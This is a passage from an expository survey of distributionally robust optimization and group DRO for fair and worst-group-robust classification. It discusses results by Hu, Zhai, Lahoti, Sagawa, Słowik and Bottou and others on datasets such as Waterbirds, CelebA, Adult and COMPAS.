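In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) found a basic problem with applying this kind of DRO to classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every mistake has the same loss. The worst reweighting moves as much weight onto the mistakes as the ball allows, and the resulting error depends only on how many mistakes there are. So the worst-case error ranks models exactly as their average error does, except that all models whose worst-case error reaches 100% are tied.

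Of the two models in the opening section, group DRO selects B, which serves the minority better. Without group labels, DRO applied to error rates selects A, which makes fewer mistakes overall, because the error rates don't show that A's mistakes are concentrated in one group.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, which is larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one, so DRO can give some mistakes more weight than others. But Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a binary classifier trained this way is also a solution of ordinary average-loss training with a steeper loss, which penalizes bad predictions even more. They expect the steeper loss to make the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate more robust. They also show that with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO can make the same predictions as the best classifier for the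 training distribution.

This doesn't contradict Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. A linear model could not fit both of their groups perfectly, so the shape of the loss affected which group the model favoured. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Hu's result, and because of it they warn against using the method for loans or admissions. The bound remains valid, but if it is loose, the "minority" that training protects may just be a collection of hard cases from every group.

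Hu and colleagues propose a fix in which the user divides the data into groups and only the groups' shares can change. On Adult, a census dataset where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, they grouped people by income class. The worst-case error under limited changes in the class shares was 30.4% for both average-loss training and DRO without groups. DRO with groups reduced this to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The fix also requires group labels, so it abandons the original aim of doing without them.

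### Outliers

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and also resist corrupted data. Zhai and colleagues set out to answer this after testing DRO on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They found that DRO did worse than average-loss training and that its accuracy rose and fell sharply during training.

To test whether outliers were the cause, they trained a model to minimize average loss, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which made DRO erratic again but hardly affected average-loss training. This second result is more convincing because flipped labels are certainly errors, while the examples deleted in the first test might have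 included members of a minority that the model served badly.

Their method, DORO, builds the deletion into training. At each step it removes the small fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing of several overlapping groups. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, and the CivilComments task is to detect toxicity in online comments.

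| Worst-group accuracy | Average-loss | DRO (CVaR) | DORO (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Plain DRO beats average-loss training only on CelebA. DORO does better on all three datasets, though its lead on COMPAS is tiny.

These figures also depend on group labels. Zhai and colleagues kept the labels out of training but used them on validation data to choose the settings and to decide which version of the model to keep. The choice of version matters a great deal, because the worst-group accuracy of plain CVaR on CelebA had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across passes through the data. They tried several ways of choosing without labels, found none satisfactory, and called this a large open question. A developer with no labels couldn't expect the accuracies in the table.

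The theory is also weaker than it first looks. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities, one of which grows with $\epsilon$. That quantity improves on the bound Cauchy–Schwarz already gives only if $\epsilon$ is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share of the data. CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.1%. In their tests, 0.5% worked best, and several experiments used 1%, which is enough to exclude the entire group.

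*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) states that the DORO algorithm has no formal guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. DORO helps when the outliers are harder to fit than the minority. If the minority is harder to fit, the algorithm excludes the people it should protect, and a developer can't tell from the loss alone which case applies.

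### Looking for groups in the features

Lahoti and colleagues used more information than the loss. If mistakes cluster among people with similar features, they probably come from a badly served group, whereas random labelling errors should be scattered. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model, the adversary, sees each person's features and true label but not the group, and learns to give more weight to regions where the main model makes mistakes. The main model then trains on the reweighted data, and the two take turns. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary that worked best on these small datasets was linear, so it could find broad regions but couldn't single out individual oddities. (Other researchers later used a first model's mistakes to find neglected examples, as in the method called Just Train Twice.)

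The next table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Each figure is for the group with the lowest AUC. LSAC is a dataset on law school admissions.

| Lowest group AUC | Average-loss | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
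| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Lahoti and colleagues selected ARL's settings by overall AUC, without group labels, so their experiment is a fairer test of the unlabelled case than DORO's. ARL improved on average-loss training by about one point on two datasets and not at all on COMPAS. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues, which is meant to protect the worst-served group, did far worse than average-loss training on LSAC and COMPAS, however it was tuned.

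The result on COMPAS is probably due to its features containing less information about race. A linear model could infer race from the features and label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. Lahoti and colleagues also suspected noisy labels. NeurIPS 2020 accepted the paper, but its reviewers still wanted a clear explanation of why race was not identifiable on COMPAS. The meta-review called this "of critical importance" because so many researchers use the dataset as a benchmark.

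A separate test on Adult showed that ARL doesn't solve the outlier problem either. Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels, with DRO set to protect any group of at least 20%. The two methods performed almost equally well for women until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's performance dropped sharply, but ARL's also got worse as the noise increased.

They also compared ARL with a method that uses group labels to narrow the gap in false positive rates between groups. On Adult, the lowest group AUC under that method was 0.835, below the 0.867 of average-loss training, which looks like levelling down.

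### When the labels are wrong

A common middle case between full labels and none is for developers to guess group membership from a proxy such as a postcode. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* lists this as one of six approaches to fairness with incomplete demographic data.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bounded the harm wrong labels can do. Suppose a lender ensures that every *labelled* group has an approval rate at least as high as the overall rate. If 10% of a true group's members have the wrong label, and the errors leave the group's size unchanged, the true group's approval rate can be at most 10 percentage points below the overall rate. If 30% have the wrong label, it can be at most 30 points below. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

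Their first remedy uses DRO to handle uncertainty about who belongs to each group now, rather than uncertainty about future shift. For each group, they consider every distribution that the known rate of labelling errors would allow, and require the fairness condition to hold under the worst of them. Their second remedy needs a small extra dataset with both true and guessed labels, which they use to estimate how often each true group receives each guessed label. These estimates rule out many distributions that DRO has to allow for.

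They tested both remedies on Adult, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, grouped by education. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Training that treated the noisy labels as correct violated the conditions on the true groups more as the noise increased. Both remedies satisfied the conditions on average at every noise level, but made more errors overall. DRO generally made more errors than the second remedy.

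With correct labels, by contrast, the fairness condition barely raised the error rate on Adult, from 14.5% to 14.6%. Most of the accuracy lost when labels were unreliable therefore came from not knowing who was in which group. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. If postcodes are wrong mainly for poorer members of a group, a developer would need to know that to estimate the error rates properly.

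### Work from 2025 and 2026

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop the assumption that one model has to serve everybody. They jointly train several classifiers and a rule that assigns each person to one of them based on their features. They aim for each resulting group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a single shared classifier (which they call rationality) or with any other group's classifier (envy-freeness).

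In the earlier example with models A and B, this might avoid the trade-off altogether, since the majority and the minority could each have their own boundary if a person's features are enough to tell which one suits them. Cai and colleagues report that their method outperformed baselines that had access to the sensitive attributes. But their definition applies only to the groups that the algorithm creates. An ethnic minority scattered across several of these groups has no guarantee, because a group's average error can fall while the error for some of its members rises. The chi-square bound is loose, but it covers every group above a certain size.

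*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with finite data, no learning procedure for binary classification can always avoid unequal performance across groups, even if the data contain no errors and a perfectly accurate rule exists. The proof concerns the worst-case data source, so it doesn't imply that a typical dataset will produce a large gap. It also concerns inequality between groups, which a method can reduce without helping the worst-served group.

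A developer who has trained a model without group labels also needs a way to check whether it worked, and Lahoti and colleagues list this need among the limitations of their method. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows how much an audit can miss. In its experiments, a method that adjusts decisions after training lowered accuracy for the worst-served intersectional group (one defined by several attributes together) by 13.3 percentage points on average. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by only 3.2 points, so most of the drop in accuracy came from a change in how often the model predicted each outcome. An auditor with labels for only one of the attributes could not have calculated either figure.

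## Training on the worst of several labelled groups

With a group label on every training example, developers no longer have to guess from the losses which examples come from a neglected group. They can measure each group's loss and concentrate on the worst. Sagawa and colleagues worked out how to do this with large neural networks, and much later research uses their algorithm and datasets. (Fairness researchers call the same objective minimax fairness.)

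### Birds, hair colour and negation

Each of their three datasets contains an attribute that predicts the label in most but not all training examples. They made one group for every combination of attribute and label.

The bird dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model could classify 95% of the pictures correctly from the background alone. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

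In CelebA, the blond-hair task from the previous section, the attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

The third dataset, MultiNLI, has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation to produce a contradiction, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" predict that label. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first.

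These experiments test whether group DRO stops a model from relying on a spurious correlation. Such reliance may make some models unfair, but this is a narrower question than fairness. Only CelebA's groups involve a social attribute, and the harm there is that a model gets blond men's hair colour wrong. The other groups are defined using the background of a bird photo or words like "never", which have no bearing on anyone's rights.

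### How the algorithm shifts weight

An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group currently had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and change it gradually. If every step used all the training data, the update would be

$$q_g^{(t)}=\frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta_q L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)}{\sum_{k} q_k^{(t-1)}\exp\big(\eta_q L_k(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)},\qquad
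\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g^{(t)}\nabla L_g(\theta^{(t-1)}).$$

The first equation multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The second moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the weighted loss. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the parameters change, respectively.

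Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and $\eta_q=1$. The exponentials of the losses are about 1.22 and 3.32. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives 0.61 and 1.66, and dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The second group's gradient now counts almost three times as much as the first's.

If the losses never changed, the second group's weight would be 0.88 after another step and 0.95 after a third. Normally, the extra weight brings the second group's loss down, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal. If one group's loss stays highest however the model changes, that group ends up with nearly all the weight.

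In practice, training uses small random batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any point with zero slope is a global minimum), the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for networks is experimental.

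### Networks that fit every training example

The weights have little effect once a network fits all its training data. Suppose the two losses above were 0.002 and 0.012. The same update would give weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025, and both gradients would be close to zero. A model with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both average-loss training and group DRO.

Modern networks can easily reach this point. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, until both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CelebA, average-loss training and group DRO both gave near-perfect training accuracy in every group, but 41.1% accuracy on new pictures from the worst group, blond men.

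The remedy was regularization, which restrains a model so that it can't fit the training data perfectly. One kind adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameter values. The usual setting for ResNet50 is $\lambda=0.0001$, but the experiments used 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Another is early stopping, which here meant training for one pass through the data for the image networks and three for BERT.

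| Worst-group test accuracy | Full training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average-loss | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average-loss | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, average-loss | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

(A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.)

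Training accuracy shows why regularization matters. With the strong penalty on CelebA, neither method could fit all the training examples. Under average-loss training, the worst group's training accuracy fell to 40.4%, while group DRO kept it at 93.4%. The penalty also brought test accuracy closer to training accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to the test set.

Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly after full training. That fits CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead. The early-stopping figures, however, make group DRO look better than it should, because stopping early hurt average-loss training on both image datasets. A developer using average-loss training would not have stopped that early.

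### Against a simpler remedy

To make the comparison fairer, Sagawa and colleagues tuned average-loss training, group DRO and upweighting separately, choosing for each the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Upweighting, the obvious simple alternative to group DRO, draws training examples from every group equally often, so on CelebA each picture of a blond man appears about 29 times as often as it otherwise would.

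| Test accuracy | Average-loss | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of what group DRO does. On MultiNLI it is worse than doing nothing, apparently because it puts too much emphasis on the rare group at the others' expense. Group DRO is the only method that helps on all three. (Later researchers compared it with other simple ways of balancing the data, and its lead became harder to find.)

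The averages don't show how many people gain or lose from the trade. A thousand CelebA pictures with the same group proportions as the training set would include between eight and nine blond men. Average-loss training gets about four of them wrong, and group DRO gets about one wrong. But total mistakes rise from 51 to 71, so group DRO makes about 24 more mistakes on everyone else. Those extra mistakes hardly matter for hair colour but might matter in a medical test.

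Part of group DRO's lead comes from an additional correction for group size. Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds' smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new pictures than in training, while for the largest group the drop was only 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for overfitting to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

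where $L_g$ is the training loss, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 pictures, but only about 0.03 to the loss of the largest group, which has roughly 3,500. Training then continues to work on the small group after its measured loss has fallen below the others.

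The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It may explain all of group DRO's lead over upweighting on Waterbirds. Without it, group DRO reached 84.6% or 86.0%, below upweighting's 88.0%, although those runs had less tuning.

Tuning was easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues could make as many composite pictures as they wanted, so they gave the Waterbirds validation set equal numbers of each bird on each background. A validation set with the same imbalance as the training data would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, so one picture would have changed the measured accuracy for that group by about 7 points. They acknowledge that tuning on such a set would be noisier.

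They also tested slightly wrong groups. On CelebA, they replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% for average-loss training with the same kind of penalty. So the groups don't have to be exactly right, at least when one of the attributes is a good proxy for the one that matters.

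### When group DRO is the same as reweighting

Upweighting gives every group the same weight, but a developer could choose other weights. Could the right choice make group DRO unnecessary?

The service from the previous section, which predicts one number $\theta$ for everybody, shows when it could. Everyone in group 1 has a true value of $-1$. Suppose the values in group 2 now scatter around $+1$ with a variance of 2. With squared loss, the expected losses are

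$$L_1=(\theta+1)^2,\qquad L_2=(\theta-1)^2+2.$$

Weighting the groups equally gives $\theta=0$, with losses of 1 and 3. Group DRO raises $\theta$ to 0.5, where both losses are 2.25. Average-loss training gives the same answer if group 2 makes up 75% of the data, because the mean is then 0.5.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, under mild conditions, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss over some mixture of the groups. But the mixture depends on the solution, so finding the right mixture is in general about as hard as solving the DRO problem. The equivalence therefore doesn't make upweighting as good as group DRO. Weighting the groups equally is only one guess at the mixture, and it was a bad guess on MultiNLI.

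When the loss isn't convex, the right mixture may not exist. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$:

$$L_1=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad L_2=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is tiny. At $w=0$ both losses are about 0.76, and moving in either direction raises one of them, so group DRO chooses $w=0$. But with equal weights, $w=0$ is the top of a hill. Moving to $w=2$ lowers the average loss from 0.76 to about 0.12 by making the second loss very low, while the first rises to nearly 1. With unequal weights, $w=0$ isn't even a flat point. No weighting can make average-loss training choose the solution that treats the two groups alike.

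Słowik and Bottou prove that at every local minimum of group DRO, some mixture of the groups has an average loss with zero slope. If no mixture had zero slope, some direction would lower every group's loss at once, including the largest, so the point couldn't be a minimum. They expect that in large networks this zero-slope point is rarely a local maximum of the mixture's loss, though they say more evidence is needed. They also note that the usual algorithms, which repeatedly reduce a weighted average loss, would not find such maxima anyway. For practical purposes, they regard group DRO as training on a well-chosen mixture of the data.

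### No universal way to set up the problem

The mixture that group DRO in effect chooses depends on the allowances that Słowik and Bottou propose subtracting from the groups' losses. In the example with scattered values, the lowest loss any model can reach for group 2 alone is 2. If the developer subtracts this amount from group 2's loss, DRO chooses $\theta=0$ instead of 0.5. If group 2's variance were 4 or more and there were no allowance, DRO would choose $\theta=1$, the same value it would choose if group 2 were the only group.

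The better answer depends on why group 2's values scatter, which we can't tell from the loss figures. If the developer recorded the values badly, this is the bad-camera case from the opening section, and the allowance makes sense. If people in group 2 have more varied needs, their higher loss is a real disadvantage, and someone might think group 1 should give up some accuracy to reduce it.

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that any local minimum of the average loss on any mixture is a local minimum of some DRO problem with allowances. Setting each group's allowance equal to the model's loss on that group gives such a problem. Ordinary average-loss training therefore also solves a DRO problem, in which the allowances offset the minority's higher loss. So knowing that a developer used DRO is little help in judging whether the result is fair, unless the developer also states the allowances.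 Słowik and Bottou conclude that there is "no universal way" to set up a DRO problem that ensures a socially acceptable result, just as no training set is right for every purpose.

They advise developers to start by finding the best performance the chosen kind of model can reach on each group separately. If that isn't acceptable for some group, DRO can't help, and developers should look for the cause, such as poor data or an inadequate model. If it is acceptable for every group, DRO can produce a single model that does nearly as well on each. Developers should then deploy that model experimentally and examine its worst mistakes for signs of a group that nobody had listed.

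### Why large networks cancel the weights

Regularization made group DRO work, but developers usually want large networks that fit their data closely. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained with upweighting rather than group DRO. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Widening the network reduced average error but raised worst-group error above 60%.

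Their explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. Memorizing an example here means fitting it through accidental details that don't help with any other example.

If the background gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training pictures of birds, a network that relies on the background has to memorize the other 50. If the bird's shape is harder to read and gives the wrong label for 10% of pictures in every group, a network that relies on shape has to memorize 100. Both networks can fit the training set perfectly. The one that relies on the background has fewer pictures to memorize, but it will fail on new pictures of waterbirds on land. Giving the 50 pictures more weight doesn't change how many pictures each network has to memorize.

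Removing majority pictures can make relying on shape require less memorization than relying on the background. If the developer keeps only 50 of the 950 majority pictures, relying on the background still means memorizing 50 pictures, while relying on shape means memorizing about 10 of the remaining 100. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CelebA by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the small network trained with upweighting on all the data, and the two had about the same average error. It's surprising that discarding so much data should help, but the memorization account predicts it.

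Simulations also supported the account. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the majority and minority equally large, bigger models no longer did worse on the worst group. They also proved a version of this result for linear classifiers, in which a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, while a small model's can stay below a quarter. But the proof assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, a much more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds.

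Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. A linear model with three parameters and two training examples illustrates their argument. The parameter values that fit both examples perfectly form a line. With squared loss, each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the two examples' input vectors, so the parameters always stay in the plane that contains their starting point and those two directions. This plane crosses the line at a single point. The weights affect the path the parameters take and how quickly they move, but if the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must end at that point.

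The same holds with more examples if there are more parameters than examples and no example's input is a linear combination of the others. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Average-loss training, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. For regression, they also proved that reweighted training of very wide neural networks converges to the same predictions as average-loss training, if each example's weight converges to a positive value.

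When a linear classifier is trained with the usual logistic loss, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the two classes, however the training examples are weighted.

Weak regularization doesn't prevent this. In the regression case, if a penalty still lets the training loss fall below $\epsilon$, a wide network's predictions differ from those of unpenalized average-loss training by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the digit experiment, all three methods ended at the same point with a penalty of 0.1, and they separated with a penalty of 10 but could no longer fit the training data. This matches the CelebA results, where group DRO did better than the other methods only after the penalty had lowered training accuracy.

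The theorems in the 2022 work establish less than its title suggests. They cover linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time, so they don't apply to a developer who stops after one pass. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that with early stopping, reweighting can beat average-loss training on some easy tasks. The theorems do rule out group DRO as a drop-in replacement for average-loss training in a large network with everything else unchanged.

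Because the end point of training depends on the starting point and the training examples, Zhai and colleagues suggest starting from a better pretrained model or adding more varied data. They also suggest changing the loss, for example so that a classifier has to leave wider margins for smaller groups. Słowik and Bottou suggest thinking of regularization as replacing each training example with a small cloud of similar ones. A network that can fit every original example may be unable to fit all the clouds, in which case some loss remains and the group weights can still affect training.

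### Allowing for uncertainty within groups

Group DRO protects against any change in the groups' shares, but it takes the data within each group as given. With 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, that is a strong assumption. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the uncertainty set so that each group's own distribution can also move:

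$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}\ \text{ for every } g\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ can again be any set of shares. $W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. The limit applies to the largest move, measured between the network's internal representations of examples rather than their pixels. Small groups have larger limits, and on Waterbirds the smallest group's limit is about eight times the largest group's.

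A Wasserstein set can include examples that nobody has collected, whereas the chi-square ball in the previous section could only reweight examples that already existed. The argument that weights cancel out therefore doesn't apply directly to a Wasserstein set. Jo and colleagues split standard datasets so that the minority group differed between the training and test data. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under these conditions, while theirs continued to do well.

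Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, using the Adult census dataset with six groups defined by race and income. They trained on data with equal numbers at every education level and tested on the natural mix. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for average-loss training, 3% for a form of DRO that ignores groups, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their method.

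The jump from 8% to 56% is large partly because average-loss training barely distinguished high earners at all. Its unweighted average accuracy across the six groups was 55%, only slightly above the 50% that a model would score by predicting a low income for everybody. Such a model would be right about all of three groups and none of the other three. The further gain from 56% to 61% is about the size of the variation between runs. Konti and colleagues provide better evidence that uncertainty within groups matters by varying the share of highly educated people in the test data. Group DRO then fell to between 40% and 45%, while their method stayed at 60% or above.

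*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, a 2021 variant that combines group weights with weights on individual examples, so that weights can differ within a group. It is meant for cases where the listed groups don't capture every spurious correlation.

Other recent work tries to keep the group weights from becoming too extreme. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to lung scans, where one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training examples. On small datasets like this, fast updates can put all the weight on a single hard group. The remedy is a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same penalty for speech:

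$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \Big[\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u)\Big],$$

where $u$ gives every group the same weight and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from it. The best weights are then proportional to $\exp(L_g/\lambda)$. For losses of 0.2 and 1.2 with $\lambda=1$, they are 0.27 and 0.73, the same as after one step of the ordinary algorithm. But here they stay at those values as long as the losses do, whereas the ordinary algorithm would keep moving towards 0 and 1.

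The penalty weakens the formal link between fairness and distribution shift. In this example, the maximum of the quantity in brackets is 0.82, between the average loss of 0.7 and the worst-group loss of 1.2. Training a model to minimize this maximum partly protects its worst group, but it no longer minimizes that group's loss, so it no longer prepares the model equally for every possible mix of groups.

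Standard group DRO can also make fine-tuned language models perform worse. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine types of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. They scored the models by F1, which combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right, on a scale of 0 to 100. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models compared with ordinary fine-tuning, by an average of 1.91 points for the main labels and 1.64 for the more detailed ones.

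They attribute this partly to noise. A small batch may contain few or no examples of a rare group, so the group's measured loss fluctuates, and its weight fluctuates with it. Because the weights must sum to one, raising one group's weight also lowers the others'. Their version averages each group's loss over time, gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, and never reduces the weight of the rest. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four models, by an average of 1.08 points.

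## What the spurious-correlation benchmarks showed

Group DRO gives rare groups more influence, uses a group label on every training example, and usually comes with strong regularization and careful tuning. Its large lead over average-loss training in the original experiments might therefore have come from one or more of these simpler factors rather than from minimizing the worst group's loss.

### Training twice

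Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, got much of the same benefit without a worst-case objective and without group labels in the training data. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way to minimize average loss, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set in which each listed example appears many times and every other example appears once.
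4. Train a second model on the new set, again minimizing average loss.

Stopping early matters because a network that trains for long enough gets every training example right, leaving no mistakes to list. A network that stops early has typically learned to use the background of a bird picture but hasn't yet memorized the exceptions, where the background doesn't match the bird. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how useful its mistakes are. If the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures and the network follows the background 98% of the time, it gets 98% of the exceptions wrong (4.9% of all pictures) and 2% of the rest (1.9% of all pictures). Exceptions then make up 72% of its mistakes but only 5% of the data.

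Liu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Compared with average-loss training, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. Just Train Twice also did much better than CVaR, the form of DRO that trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. CVaR reselects those examples at every step, whereas Just Train Twice selects its examples once.

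### Balancing the data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on the same four datasets. Four of the methods only balance the data. They balance either the classes (such as blond and not blond) or the groups (such as blond men), either by discarding examples from the larger ones (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting).

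For every method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and regularization strength, and ran each combination five times. They kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No group labels in training* | | | | | |
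| Average-loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| *Group labels in training* | | | | | |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
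| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO had the highest average, but its lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling groups averaged 82.2%, while group DRO and reweighting groups both averaged 81.3%. MultiNLI was also the only dataset on which the three methods that use group labels differed by a statistically significant amount.

The figures for average-loss training are perhaps more surprising. Its worst-group accuracy here is 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 47.8% and 63.7% in the original group DRO experiments, where it was also tuned. Group DRO's advantage therefore shrinks from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds. The wider search over settings is probably the main reason.

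Just Train Twice also looks worse after the same change, closing about 9% of the gap to group DRO by these figures instead of 75%. On CelebA it does worse than average-loss training. In principle it shouldn't, because the two methods are identical when each mistake is listed only once. But Idrissi and colleagues only tried listing each mistake four or more times, and the method's results on CelebA varied a lot between runs.

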